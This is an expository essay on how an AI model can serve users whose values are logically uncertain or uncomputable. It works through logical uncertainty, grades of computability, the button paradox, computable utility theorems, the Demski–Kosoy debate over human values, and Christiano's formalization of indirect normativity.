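# Aligning agents with users whose values are logically uncertain or non-computable

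## The problem and the concepts it uses

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses among actions, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Many agents act for someone else, the user, and are judged by the user's values. Theories of such agents mostly assume that these values, once stated, determine how good each option is. But sometimes the agent cannot work out what the values imply, because the calculation would take too long or because no algorithm can perform it. How the agent should then serve the user is a question for decision theory, mathematical logic and AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

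Suppose an assistant must spend a user's money on one of two conservation projects. Project A restores a wetland, and project B buys hill forest. The user cares only about how many native species will still be alive in the region in five hundred years. She has a computer model of the region that she and the assistant both accept as exact. Running the model on each project would show which is better, but a full run takes longer than the five hundred years it describes. The assistant has the model's code, the starting data and a precise statement of what the user wants, but still cannot tell which project is better by her values.

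### Utility, priors, policies and machines

A utility function gives a number to every complete way things could turn out, with higher numbers for better outcomes. This user's function is simple: a history of the region that ends with 50 native species gets 50. A prior is the set of probabilities an agent starts from, before any further evidence comes in. Suppose the coming centuries will be either wet or dry, and the assistant's prior gives 0.7 to wet and 0.3 to dry. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities it might lead to, each weighted by its probability:

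EU(a) = Σ P(w | a) × U(w)

Here a is the option, and the sum runs over the possible histories w, which philosophers usually call worlds. Suppose the model, if anyone could finish running it, would show that project A leaves 50 species in a wet climate and 10 in a dry one, while project B leaves 35 in either. Then A has an expected utility of 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 10 = 38 and B has 35, so the assistant should fund A, the wetland project.

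Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, describe the textbook method for making a good decision, which is to evaluate what would happen under each available action and return the one with the most expected utility. They object that this method is incomplete because it doesn't specify which actions count as available or what "would happen" means for an action that a deterministic agent will never take. The assistant's difficulty is different, because it knows its two options and how the model treats each, but the 50, the 10 and the 35 are outputs of programs that nobody has finished running.

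A policy is a rule that specifies an action for every sequence of observations the agent might make. "Fund the wetland, but move the remaining money to the forest if the first ten years are dry" is a policy. Theorists often compare whole policies instead of single actions, because an early action may be worth taking only for what the agent learns from it.

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It follows a finite program, reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape one step at a time, and either halts or runs forever. One very simple machine moves along its tape until it meets a 1 and then halts. On a tape that begins 0001 it stops at the fourth square; on a tape with nothing but zeros it never stops. Since Turing machines can carry out any ordinary algorithm, "no Turing machine does it" is the usual precise version of "no algorithm does it". A number or function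 is computable if some Turing machine gives it to any requested accuracy and then halts. (There are weaker grades, in which an algorithm approaches the number without ever being able to certify how close it is.)

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, combines all these pieces. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts it with more realistic agents. AIXI's prior covers every computable environment. A program of length ℓ that reproduces what the agent has seen gets a weight of 2 to the power −ℓ, so shorter programs count for more, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected reward under those weights. AIXI would have no trouble with the conservation model because it is defined as having unlimited processing power, but for the same reason it is uncomputable.

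### Logical uncertainty

Someone who wonders which card is on top of a shuffled deck has empirical uncertainty, which they can resolve only by looking. Someone who wonders what the millionth decimal digit of π is could work it out with enough arithmetic, because the definition of π already fixes the digit. This second kind of uncertainty, about what follows from facts one already has, is called logical uncertainty. Bloom and Demski, in *Logical Uncertainty*, also describe it as uncertainty about computations.

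Empirical and logical uncertainty can apply to the same event. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer whose algorithm we know but whose output we do not. We may be empirically uncertain about the output because the input came from a coin toss we didn't see, or logically uncertain because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even and we haven't done the calculation. Soares and Fallenstein give a mechanical example in which a ball goes into a box containing an elaborate contraption. An observer may know every part of the contraption and still be unable to work out which chute the ball will leave by.

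It seems natural to handle both kinds with probabilities. The digit of π at position 10 to the power 100 is far out of practical reach, so *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) gives each of the ten possibilities a probability of about 1/10, as most people would. The assistant could reason in the same way. Suppose it runs a coarse, quick version of the model and concludes that project A's wet-climate figure is equally likely to be 50 or 38. The average is 44, so A's expected utility falls to 0.7 × 44 + 0.3 × 10 = 33.8, and the forest, at 35, becomes the better choice. If the true figure is 50, choosing the forest is a mistake, but a reasonable one for an agent that cannot finish running the full model.

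Probability theory in its usual form has no room for this reasoning. The relevant axioms appear in Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*. Fix a theory T, that is, some axioms together with everything provable from them. An assignment P of numbers between 0 and 1 to sentences is coherent with respect to T if it meets two conditions:

- P(φ) = 1 whenever T proves φ.
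- P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ) whenever T proves that φ and ψ are not both true.

The first condition is enough to cause a problem, because it makes a coherent P give probability 1 to the true output of every program that halts. The step-by-step record of such a program's run amounts to a proof of its output. Philosophers call this property logical omniscience. A coherent assistant would have known the 50, the 10 and the 35 from the start.

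Restricting the first condition to obvious truths doesn't help, because the second still implies omniscience. Suppose T proves that A implies B. Then A and not-B exclude each other, so P(A) + P(not-B) is the probability of "A or not-B" and cannot exceed 1. Since P(not-B) = 1 − P(B), P(A) ≤ P(B). Let A be "1 + 1 = 2" and let B be the true statement about the millionth digit of π. Since B is provable, T proves that A implies B, so B must be at least as probable as 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues trace the recognition of this problem back at least to I. J. Good in 1950.

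Following the theory can lead to absurd actions. The philosopher Ian Hacking discussed Leonard Savage's puzzle about a person who must bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, the person has to compute the digit, even when the computation costs more than the prize. Hacking proposed relaxing the theory so that it requires P(A) ≤ P(B) only once the reasoner has proved that A implies B. This permits doubt but doesn't specify what the probabilities should be before the proof. A reasoner could be certain that a program will output 0 and equally certain that it will output 1, without breaking any rule until it has proved that the program cannot do both.

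The problem also arises outside mathematics. To learn from evidence by Bayes' rule, a reasoner needs the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, and Bloom and Demski point out that it can supply this only by knowing what the hypothesis implies. If the assistant doubted the conservation model, it might want to test the model against last year's bird count, but it would first have to work out what the model predicts for that year.

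### Why no algorithm is coherent about arithmetic

For arithmetic, no algorithm is coherent, however long it runs. Call a theory sound if everything it proves is true. No computable probability assignment agrees with all the consequences of a sound theory whose axioms an algorithm can list and which can describe computations, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Demski and Garrabrant connect this to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, by which no algorithm can extend such a theory to settle every sentence without contradiction.

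Suppose an algorithm could compute a coherent P to any accuracy. We could then go through all the sentences of arithmetic in order and build up a collection, starting with none. At each stage, the sentences collected so far have a joint probability above zero. That probability is split between the case where the next sentence is true and the case where it is false, so at least one of the two cases also has probability above zero. We compute both probabilities more and more precisely until we can tell that one is positive, then add the sentence or its negation accordingly. Since P gives 0 to anything the theory refutes, the collection never contradicts the theory, and in the end it contains, for each sentence, either that sentence or its negation. Gödel's theorem rules out any algorithm that produces such a collection.

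The problem is harder if P must give probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic, including those that cannot be proved from the axioms. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, study Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir's well-known framework, in which an arithmetical sentence has probability 1 exactly when it is true. A formula of arithmetic that defined the probabilities would therefore also define arithmetical truth, and Alfred Tarski proved that no formula does. Gaifman and Snir responded by requiring definability only for simple empirical sentences, but Mercier and colleagues object that this leaves out the arithmetic, which was the reason for having a rich language. They build a weaker framework based on provability instead. It yields probabilities that are definable in arithmetic, but none that an algorithm can compute.

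An agent that runs on a real computer therefore has to hold some incoherent beliefs. According to Demski and Garrabrant, Bayesian updating on theorems does not fix this for an agent that starts with computable, slightly incoherent probabilities. None of its initial hypotheses is correct about all of mathematics, and its beliefs swing about instead of settling as it conditions on more true theorems. It needs another standard of good reasoning that a limited reasoner can meet.

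### The world, the consequences, the values

An assistant may not know which option is best because it lacks facts about the world. In the conservation case, it doesn't know whether the climate will be wet or dry, and better observations would help.

An agent may also know a user's values perfectly well but not know what they imply. "As many surviving species as possible" is clear enough, but the agent still has to calculate what follows from it. This ignorance would persist even if the agent had no uncertainty about the world. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that is certain of one exact mathematical description of its universe but still uncertain about most of what the description implies. More thought can reduce this kind of uncertainty, within the limits of what the agent can work out.

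The assistant may also not know the values themselves. The user may also care whether the animals suffer, or be willing to give up five species of beetle for one of otter, and never have said so. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls "human values" a notoriously imprecise term and says the dominant approach in AI makes it precise using preferences, rewards or utilities. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that agents will have to learn what to value because such things are difficult to write down. An agent's evidence about the user's values comes from what she says, what she chooses and how she reacts.

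Researchers working on value learning have often set aside the second kind of ignorance. *What is ambitious value learning?*, which introduces a series of posts on inferring a person's utility function, says that most of the posts assume infinite computing power and data. This is a sensible way to isolate the third kind, but the two are hard to separate in practice. Suppose the user says she prefers the wetland. She may be reporting what she values or guessing how the model's run would come out. If she is guessing, her guess may be no better than the assistant's. An assistant that mistakes the guess for a value will keep funding wetlands even after the calculation favors something else.

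### The button problem

Unlike the conservation model, a simpler example has no last step. There is a button and an endless sequence of days. The user's utility is 1 if someone ever presses the button and 0 if nobody does. The agent can press it on any day.

Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, discusses this case as the procrastination paradox, with payoffs of 10 and −10. Vanessa Kosoy, in a review of the post, uses 1 and 0, which represent the same preferences. Leaving the button for tomorrow does no harm on any given day, but an agent that reasons this way every day gets the worst outcome.

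A history can be written as a string with one digit per day, 1 for a day with a press and 0 for a day without one. The utility of 000100... is easy to find, because the search for a 1 ends at the fourth digit. If every digit is 0, the search never ends, because no finite number of zeros shows that the utility is 0; the next digit might be a 1. Demski adds that the agent's own source code may not settle whether a press ever occurs either, because it can be just as hard to determine whether a program ever does a certain thing.

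The user's values are precise here, and a complete record of the history would settle every fact about the world. The only difficulty is working out the number that the values assign to that record. In the plain version, the agent can avoid this difficulty by pressing the button today. That is harder if waiting brings some benefit, or if the press depends on something other than the agent, such as whether a certain program ever halts.

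An agent for users like these needs a way to evaluate options whose exact value it cannot determine. It might use estimates that improve with more computation, like the probabilities a logical inductor assigns to unproved sentences. Or it might use bounds that hold across a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions that the agent cannot choose between on the available evidence. It also needs a rule for choosing, because overlapping bounds are not enough to rank two options. Finally, it needs a way to learn from a user who may be as unsure as the agent is about what her values imply.

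## How an expected utility can fail to be computable

The assistant cannot obtain the conservation model's outputs or the button's utility, but for different reasons. A long enough run of the model would produce its outputs, whereas no run, however long, would show that nobody will ever press the button. An agent's options for handling a missing value depend on how closely an algorithm can approach it, and mathematicians grade numbers and functions on that basis.

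### Grades of computability

Variations on the button problem, with histories again written as strings of 0s and 1s, illustrate the grades.

The strictest grade is that of computable functions, whose values an algorithm can calculate to any requested accuracy. Suppose a press on day n adds 1/2ⁿ to the utility, so that pressing every day gives 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1. After reading the first ten days, an algorithm can calculate the utility to within 1/1,024, because the later days can add at most that much in total.

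A function is lower semicomputable if an algorithm can produce rising estimates that converge on its value, even if the algorithm never shows how far they still have to rise. The original button utility is an example. Its estimate starts at 0 and changes permanently to 1 if the algorithm finds a press. While the estimate is 0, the algorithm can't rule out finding a press later.

With an upper semicomputable function, the estimates fall instead. Suppose the button sets off a siren, and the user's utility is 1 if nobody ever presses it and 0 if anyone does. The estimate starts at 1 and drops to 0 at the first press.

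The estimates for a limit-computable function also converge, but they may go up and down and have no error bound. Suppose the user wants exactly one press in all of time. The estimate starts at 0, rises to 1 at the first press and returns to 0 at the second. It changes at most twice and is eventually correct on every history, but an estimate of 1 on day 1,000 may still drop to 0 later. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) compares a program that produces such estimates to an anytime algorithm, which can be stopped at any time to get a preliminary answer.

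The same grades apply to single numbers. As *On the Arithmetic Complexity of the Bandwidth of Bandlimited Signals* (2022) notes, a real number is computable exactly when algorithms can approximate it both from below and from above. One can then run both algorithms until the gap between their approximations is as small as required. An agent with only a lower approximation has lower bounds on the value but no upper bound.

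### Why a computable utility must be continuous

Two histories are close if they agree for a long time before they differ. A utility function is continuous if histories that are close enough always have nearly the same utility. Every computable utility function is continuous, because a program that halts has read only finitely many days of a history.

A program that computes a utility function U takes a history and a margin of error ε, reads the first N days of the history for some N, and returns a number within ε of the history's utility. If another history has the same first N days, the program returns the same number for it, because it never reads the later days. That number is within ε of both utilities, so they differ by at most 2ε. Such an N exists for every history and every ε, so U is continuous.

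The button problem fails the test at the history in which nobody ever presses the button. The true utility of that history, 000..., is 0, so a program asked for the utility to within 1/4 must return 1/4 or less. If it stops after reading 1,000 days, it will return the same number for the history with 1,000 zeros followed by a 1. The true utility there is 1, so the program will be wrong by at least 3/4. The same argument works however many days the program reads before stopping, with the 1 placed later.

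More computing power does not help, even if it includes a halting oracle, a device that correctly reports whether any given program halts. A program that could consult the oracle would still have to stop after reading finitely many days of the history, so the same argument would apply. The oracle would help if the agent also had a program that generates the history, because the agent could then ask whether a search through that program's output for a 1 ever halts.

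The argument gives a stronger result when each day has only finitely many possibilities. For each margin of error, a single number of days is then enough for all histories. Otherwise, for every N there would be some N-day record after which the program was still reading. These unfinished records would form an infinite tree with finitely many branches at each point. By Kőnig's lemma, such a tree contains an infinite path, which would be a history on which the program never stopped, and this is impossible.

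So a user with a computable utility function has to care less and less about later days. For any amount, however small, there is a date after which nothing can change her utility by more than that amount. The conservation user meets this condition because she only counts species at year five hundred. The condition would fail for a user who wanted the otters to survive forever and minded their extinction equally whenever it came.

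A continuous function need not be computable. For maps between infinite binary sequences, Becher and Grigorieff (2004) describe computability as continuity with a computable modulus, a rule for how much of the input determines a given amount of the output.

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski remarks that a defender of computable utilities might welcome these restrictions because they exclude the procrastination paradox and the St. Petersburg paradox, in which a gamble has an infinite expected payoff. The defender could also argue that an agent must be able to calculate a utility to use it. But an agent choosing under uncertainty uses expected utilities, which it can sometimes calculate without being able to calculate the utility of every history.

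### Three ways for the calculation to fail

Sometimes an expected utility is computable but would take too long to compute. Suppose the outcome of a project depends on 100 separate yes-or-no events, which gives 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible histories. A computer that evaluated a billion of them each second would need about forty trillion years. In *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, Lopez-Wild distinguishes computability theory, which allows any finite amount of time and memory, from complexity theory, which limits them. Lopez-Wild prefers to build decision theory on computability because it is better understood and supports more general conclusions, but grants that practical work also needs efficient algorithms. The conservation assistant has no problem by the standard of computability, which is a reason to consider complexity as well.

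An agent can sometimes estimate an expected utility well even when computing it exactly would take too long. If each history is quick to evaluate, the agent can draw 10,000 of them at random and average their utilities. For utilities between 0 and 1, the typical error is then at most 0.005. Sampling does not help the conservation assistant, because a single run of its model already takes too long, but a faster approximate model might.

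The utility function itself may also be uncomputable, as in the button problem, but the agent may still be able to compute its expected utility. Demski gives the example of an agent that assigns a probability to a first press on each day and another to no press ever. Suppose the chance of a first press on day n is 3/4 × 1/2ⁿ, and the chance that nobody ever presses is 1/4. The expected utility is then 3/4. After n days without a press, Bayes' rule gives 3/(3 + 2ⁿ), so the expected utility falls to 3/5 after one day, 3/7 after two and 3/11 after three. The agent can calculate all of these, although it has no general method for finding the utility of a complete history.

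The expected utility is always computable if the distribution and the utility function are computable and the utility function has a computable bound on its size. Lopez-Wild takes this result from Mathieu Hoyrup and Cristóbal Rojas. When histories are made of 0s and 1s, the agent can calculate the expected utility to within any margin of error. For some number N, the first N days determine the utility to within that margin, and there are only 2ᴺ possible records of those days. The agent multiplies the probability of each record by its approximate utility and adds up the results.

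Without a computable utility function, this guarantee no longer holds, and the expectation can be uncomputable even when the distribution is computable. Vanessa Kosoy makes this point against Demski with a different distribution for the same button. At the beginning of time, coin tosses generate a random program, one bit per toss. The programming language is prefix-free (no complete program is the beginning of a longer one), so the tosses end once they form a complete program. A particular five-bit program has probability 1/32. A mechanism then presses the button on day n if the program halts after n steps.

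The agent can compute the chance of a press on any particular day. In n steps the machine reads at most n bits, so the agent can try all 2ⁿ sequences of tosses, run each for n steps and count those that halt at that point. This also gives the probability of any finite record of days. But the chance that a press ever happens is the chance that a random program halts:

Ω = Σ 2^(−|p|)

The sum runs over all programs p that halt, and |p| is the length of p in bits. *Pragmatic Information, Computation, and the Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2026) gives the formula for an alphabet of any size and explains that the total is less than 1 because the weights of a prefix-free set of programs add up to at most 1, and some of that weight belongs to programs that run forever. *Inexpressibility in Exp-Minus-Log* (Carney, 2026) calls this number, known as Chaitin's constant, the canonical example of a non-computable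 real number.

Ω is uncomputable because an algorithm that could give it to any accuracy would let us solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do. For example, we could find out which programs of up to ten bits halt. We would run all programs side by side, a few steps at a time, and add up the weights of those that had halted, until the total was less than 1/1,024 short of Ω. Any further program of ten bits or fewer would add at least 1/1,024 by halting, which would take the total past Ω, so none of the remaining ones ever halts. The same method would work for programs of any length.

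Ω is therefore the expected utility of leaving the button to the random program, and it is lower semicomputable. Suppose the agent could instead take an option worth exactly 0.6. The total weight of the programs that have halted so far is a lower bound on Ω, and it rises as more programs halt. If the bound passes 0.6, the agent knows that the random program is the better choice. If Ω is 0.55, the bound never reaches 0.6, but the agent cannot tell from the bound alone whether it will pass 0.6 later. The agent might also get an upper bound by proving that some programs never halt, but no algorithm produces upper bounds that converge to Ω.

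Comparing two such options can be even harder. Suppose the agent must choose between two random programs in different languages, and the lower bounds on their values are currently 0.41 and 0.38. As the calculation continues, the lead may change any number of times. If the true values differ, the better option eventually takes the lead for good, but the agent gets no signal when this has happened. The difference between the values is limit-computable, and its estimates can rise or fall.

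Watching the button doesn't make the expectation computable either. Let s be the chance that a press occurs within the first n days, which the agent can compute. After n days without a press, the chance of a later one is (Ω − s)/(1 − s). If the agent could compute this number, it could compute Ω from it. So all these updated expectations are uncomputable, whereas in Demski's example they were all easy to compute. An agent that works with expectations directly still needs to be able to compute them, and a computable distribution doesn't ensure that it can.

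### Values above the limit-computable grade

Some utilities can't be computed even as the limit of estimates that may go up and down. Suppose the user wants people to keep pressing the button, so her utility is 1 if there are infinitely many presses and 0 otherwise. If an algorithm's estimates converged to the right utility on every history, we could construct a history of 1s (presses) and 0s (no press) on which they don't. The history starts with 0s until the estimate falls below 1/2, which must happen because 0s forever would give a utility of 0. It then continues with 1s until the estimate rises above 1/2, which must happen because 1s forever would give a utility of 1, and it keeps alternating in this way. The history has infinitely many presses, so its utility is 1, but the estimate falls below 1/2 infinitely often and so can't converge to 1.

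Real numbers have a similar hierarchy, which *On the Arithmetic Complexity of the Bandwidth of Bandlimited Signals* credits to Zheng and Weihrauch. A lower semicomputable number is the least upper bound of some computable sequence. Higher levels alternate between least upper bounds and greatest lower bounds. Suppose a random program can press the button many times. For each k, the chance of at least k presses is lower semicomputable, and it never increases as k grows. The chance of infinitely many presses is the greatest lower bound of these chances, so its definition has one more alternation. According to *On the Computability of AIXI*, limit-computable sets are the highest level that an ordinary Turing machine can approach, and anything above them requires some form of halting oracle.

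Leike and Hutter prove in *On the computability of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* that Hutter's idealised agent AIXI is not limit-computable, but that approximations allowed to fall short of the best achievable value by some small ε are. Tolerating a small loss makes choosing easier in general. The values of two options may agree to fifty digits and still differ at the next, and if they are equal, calculating more digits will never prove it. An agent that accepts a tiny loss can take either option without settling whether they are equal.

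Wyeth and Hutter have since written an introduction to these higher levels, which Wyeth announced in June 2026 in a post titled *The arithmetic hierarchy of real functions*. They intend it mainly for algorithmic information theory, which includes Solomonoff induction, the prediction method AIXI uses. Solomonoff induction's probabilities are uncomputable, and valuing a policy requires adding and multiplying them, so it is useful to know whether the result is still at the same level. In the discussion under the post, Wyeth explains that the sums and products are usually lower in the hierarchy than the predictions, and concedes that a full theory for functions of real numbers is in some sense overkill. The theory also makes an extra assumption about such functions, called extensionality, which Wyeth is not sure is necessary.

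### When no policy is best

An agent that could calculate the value of every policy might still have no best policy to choose. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) changes the button's payoffs so that the first press earns 1 − 1/t if it comes on day t. A press on day 2 earns 0.5, on day 10 it earns 0.9 and on day 100 it earns 0.99. The agent can always earn more by planning to press a day later, but if it never presses, it earns nothing, which is the lowest possible payoff.

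Wyeth and Hutter prove that a best policy exists when the utility function is continuous. They also show that a pessimistic way of averaging keeps the values of certain continuous utilities lower semicomputable. The existence proof uses a property of infinite histories called compactness. Some sequence of policies has values that approach the least upper bound on the value of any policy. Since there are finitely many possible actions, infinitely many of these policies agree on the first action, infinitely many of those also agree on what to do next, and so on. These shared choices define a limiting policy. If utility is continuous, the limiting policy's value is the limit of the values in the sequence, so no policy has a higher value. In the 1 − 1/t example, where utility is not continuous, the policies "press on day 10", "press on day 100" and so on have values approaching 1, but they converge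 to never pressing, which is worth 0.

Changing the payoffs could repair the example. If never pressing earned 1, the function would be continuous and never pressing would be best. If instead each day's delay cut the reward by a tenth, a press on day t would earn (1 − 1/t) × 0.9ᵗ, and the best day would be day 4, with a payoff of about 0.49. Either change would give the agent a best policy, but the new payoffs would describe a user with different values.

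The agent could also keep the user's payoffs and accept a nearly best policy, such as pressing on day 100, which is within 0.01 of anything else it could achieve. It would have to stick to that plan, because on day 100 waiting until day 10,000 would be worth another 0.0099, and an agent that always took such an improvement would never press. A continuous utility function guarantees that a best policy exists, but a discontinuous one can have a best policy too. In the original button problem, the utility function is also discontinuous, and pressing today is a best policy.

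### Preferences that guarantee a computable utility

The agent may have no formula for the user's utility and have to work it out from her preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classical conditions for doing this with gambles whose chances are known. A person's preferences have to satisfy three axioms:

- She can rank any two gambles, with ties allowed, and her ranking is transitive: if she likes Q at least as much as P, and R at least as much as Q, then she likes R at least as much as P.
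- If she likes Q at least as much as P, she still does when a coin toss might replace either of them with the same third gamble.
- No gamble is infinitely better or worse than another. If Q ranks between P and R, then some mixture of P and R is no better than Q, and some other mixture is no worse.

Preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when there is a utility function whose expected value ranks all gambles in the same order as the preferences do. But the theorem doesn't provide an algorithm for finding that function. Lopez-Wild asks when such an algorithm exists, partly because scientists who want to predict people's choices need a utility function they can calculate with.

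Lopez-Wild keeps the second and third axioms and strengthens the first. There may be infinitely many outcomes, provided that a list of simple outcomes approximates all of them and an algorithm can compute the distances between those on the list. The real numbers and the infinite strings of 0s and 1s both qualify. A simple gamble assigns probabilities, all of them fractions, to finitely many of the listed outcomes. The strengthened axiom also requires that preferences are continuous and that, for every simple gamble, one algorithm can enumerate everything the person strictly prefers to it and another can enumerate everything she likes strictly less.

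Under these assumptions, Lopez-Wild proves that a computable, continuous utility function represents the preferences, and that it is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, which must also be computable. The proof also shows how to calculate the function from the preferences. Suppose the conservation user assigns utility 0 to 10 species surviving for certain and utility 1 to 50. She strictly prefers 35 species surviving for certain to a gamble with a 60% chance of 50 surviving and a 40% chance of 10, but she would strictly prefer the gamble if the chance of 50 were 65%. The utility of 35 species is therefore between 0.60 and 0.65, and more comparisons would narrow the range towards 0.625. The classical proof shows only that some chance exactly balances the certain outcome. The two enumerations give increasingly close lower and upper bounds on that chance, so the calculation never requires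 confirming an exact tie.

Conversely, Lopez-Wild shows that a computable utility function produces preferences that satisfy all the conditions if the space of outcomes is computably compact. This means that, given any computable list of open regions that together cover the space, an algorithm can find a number n such that the first n regions already cover it. Lopez-Wild leaves open whether the theorem holds without computable compactness. The work also doesn't cover gambles with unknown chances, where a theorem like Savage's would have to derive the person's probabilities as well as her utilities.

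The user in the button problem satisfies all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms but violates the strengthened one. She ranks gambles by the chance that someone presses the button, which is an expected utility. She prefers a certain press on any day, however distant, to a gamble with an even chance of a press today or no press ever. As the day of the certain press gets later, the resulting history gets closer to the one in which nobody ever presses, which she likes less than the gamble. Her preferences are therefore not continuous, and Lopez-Wild's theorem does not apply to her. She is rational by the classical axioms, but no algorithm computes her utility function.

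## Whether human values are like this

The user in the button problem is invented, and a designer could reasonably doubt that real people have values no algorithm can compute. Demski thinks they may, because of the way people work out what they value. Kosoy has disputed this with him at length. If some people do have such values, a theory that covers only computable utilities leaves them out, but if nobody does, a more general theory may give up useful guarantees without covering any more real users.

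### The argument from deliberation

People change their minds about what matters, and often regard the change as an improvement. The conservation user might start out caring only about the number of species and later decide that it also matters whether the animals suffer. If she trusts her later opinion more, her first one did not settle what she values. According to the Arbital entry *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a person who asks what is right is asking what her own way of deciding would conclude if she knew more, had time to consider more arguments and understood herself better.

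Demski starts from a similar idea, that a person's values are the endpoint of her philosophical deliberation about them. He points out that this deliberation has no known stopping point. At each stage she has an opinion, but a later argument may change it in either direction. If her opinions eventually settle, their limit is what she values, so her values are naturally limit-computable. Demski grants that people might also end up with a compact, computable summary of their values, but sees no reason to assume they will.

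Demski gives an example of philosophical work that might never end. Suppose someone is drawn to two pictures of the world. In one, taken from classical economics, only individuals have utility, each values only their own pleasure, and the market sets the exchange rate between one person's utility and another's. In the other, which he calls the hippie ontology, people and things have good or bad energy, and people can be on the same wavelength. Averaging would not combine the values in the two pictures, because the pictures mostly describe different entities. The person would have to do some philosophy to decide what is worth keeping from each, and new pictures could keep turning up.

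The argument only works for an idealised kind of deliberation. Suppose the person thinks alone in a sealed room, and her brain follows fixed rules and has finitely many possible states. Her brain must eventually return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats itself. An algorithm could simulate her until the first repetition and then check whether her opinions had settled. This would take impractically long, but it would end. For her values to be non-computable, she needs unlimited memory, such as a notebook that never fills up. We also have to ask her infinitely many questions, because for any finite list there is a program that contains the right answers.

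Her opinions also have to settle. She might swing between two views forever and never reach an endpoint, or she might reach different endpoints depending on which argument she heard first. The Arbital entry excludes arguments that "hack" the person's brain, but someone has to decide which arguments those are. Limit-computability describes her values only after these choices have picked out one deliberation that converges.

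### Kosoy's replies

Kosoy's most general reply is that she distrusts generalising for its own sake and would rather understand the simplest interesting case first. In her view, theorists do not yet understand agents with computable utilities well enough to say which generalisations are possible or desirable. She would accept a theory that kept all the good properties of her own and allowed more utility functions, but she does not think logical induction provides one. Demski agrees that it doesn't, though he suspects that a broader theory exists that contains both logical induction and Kosoy's theory. Kosoy's reply is a good reason to work on computable utilities now, but it does not settle what people's values are like.

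Kosoy also thinks that claims about human values are weaker evidence than results about rational agents, because it is harder to be confident about any detailed claim about what people value than about a general theory of rationality. If the best such theory restricts utility functions but still allows a rich variety, she would try to describe human values within the restriction, while checking whether the theory could do without it. Demski asks whether Kosoy is confident enough to rule out in advance, for any agent that learns values, values in which a word like "ever" ranges over endless time.

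A theorem about agents with computable utilities does not show that a particular user is one of them. The button user satisfies the classical axioms, so her exclusion from a theory does not show that she is irrational. An agent that replaced her utility with a computable one could also serve her badly. Suppose it counted only presses in the first million days, and had to choose between a machine certain to press on day two million and one with a 10% chance of pressing today. It would choose the second machine, although she would prefer the first. But such cases may be rare, and Kosoy could reply that provable guarantees in the other cases are worth the loss.

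Kosoy's third reply is that values may be more or less fixed, and that deliberation is partly a show people put on for strategic reasons. Someone might argue her way to an even split of some money, for example, because others prefer to deal with fair-minded people. Kosoy says only that she can easily entertain this view. If it were true, Demski's starting point would be a mistake, since an agent that extrapolated people's deliberation would be extrapolating the show. We would also expect people's stated principles to shift with their audience while their private choices stayed the same, and psychologists could look for that pattern. But fixed values can still be uncomputable, as they are for the button user, who never changes her mind about anything.

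Kosoy replied to the example of the two pictures of the world that people are only partly coherent, so we shouldn't expect elegant mathematics to reconcile economics with good energy. She would have the agent learn how people's preferences change, as a fact about people. She also asked Demski for a simple example of an agent whose values clearly make sense but fall outside her framework. He had suggested someone who values beautiful things whether or not anyone ever sees them, but Kosoy found this ill-defined because it doesn't specify what counts as a thing or what it means for a thing to exist. The button is a clearer example, and on that one she leans towards finitism or constructivism, views that accept only what finite steps can construct or check.

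### Uncomputable or merely expensive

No finite record of a person's choices could show that her values are uncomputable. For example, the button user would make the same choice as someone who cares only whether a press comes within the first 10¹⁰⁰ days, whenever everything at stake happens before that cut-off. The second user's utility is computable, though only with a great deal of computation. In general, any finite set of judgements that fits an uncomputable utility function also fits a computable one, which differs from it only on histories the judgements don't cover.

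An agent could ask the user whether a press on day 10²⁰⁰ would satisfy her. If she says any day will do, the simplest rule that fits her answer has no cut-off, which is some evidence that her value is uncomputable. But she may not have thought hard about such distant days, and on Demski's account her answer is an early opinion that more deliberation could overturn. Watching her deliberate wouldn't settle the question either, because she could still change an opinion she has held for fifty years.

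The difference would matter for an agent instructed to do nothing irreversible until it had calculated the user's values to within some margin. If the values were computable but required a lot of computation, the wait would eventually end. If they were only limit-computable, the agent might have the right answer for centuries without any sign that it was right. An agent that must act this year needs an estimate in either case. The dispute between Demski and Kosoy therefore matters more for what theorists can prove about an agent than for what the agent can calculate in time.

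### Indirect normativity

A designer can also define a user's values as the result of a calculation that nobody could run, and leave the agent to reason about the result. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term indirect normativity for the general approach of specifying a process for arriving at the right values instead of the values themselves. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, gives a precise version. Christiano claimed that, to his knowledge, it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

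The definition has two parts, H and T. H is a mathematical model of one person's brain. The designers collect data about the brain and define H as the output of an exhaustive search for a model that explains the data. T is an idealised computer with unlimited time and memory, which the designers can specify by formally describing a programming language. The definition then describes what would happen if H could use T. The person could build a pleasant place to work, create copies of herself and other people as colleagues, and think for as long as she liked. She eventually outputs a number, U, which the agent aims to maximise.

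U can depend on what the agent does, even though a definition already fixes its value. In the discussion under *formalizing value extrapolation*, the post in which he announced the proposal, Christiano explains that the people inside the calculation can simulate the agent. They can then set U according to what the agent does, and so reward it for acting well or for replacing itself with a better kind of agent.

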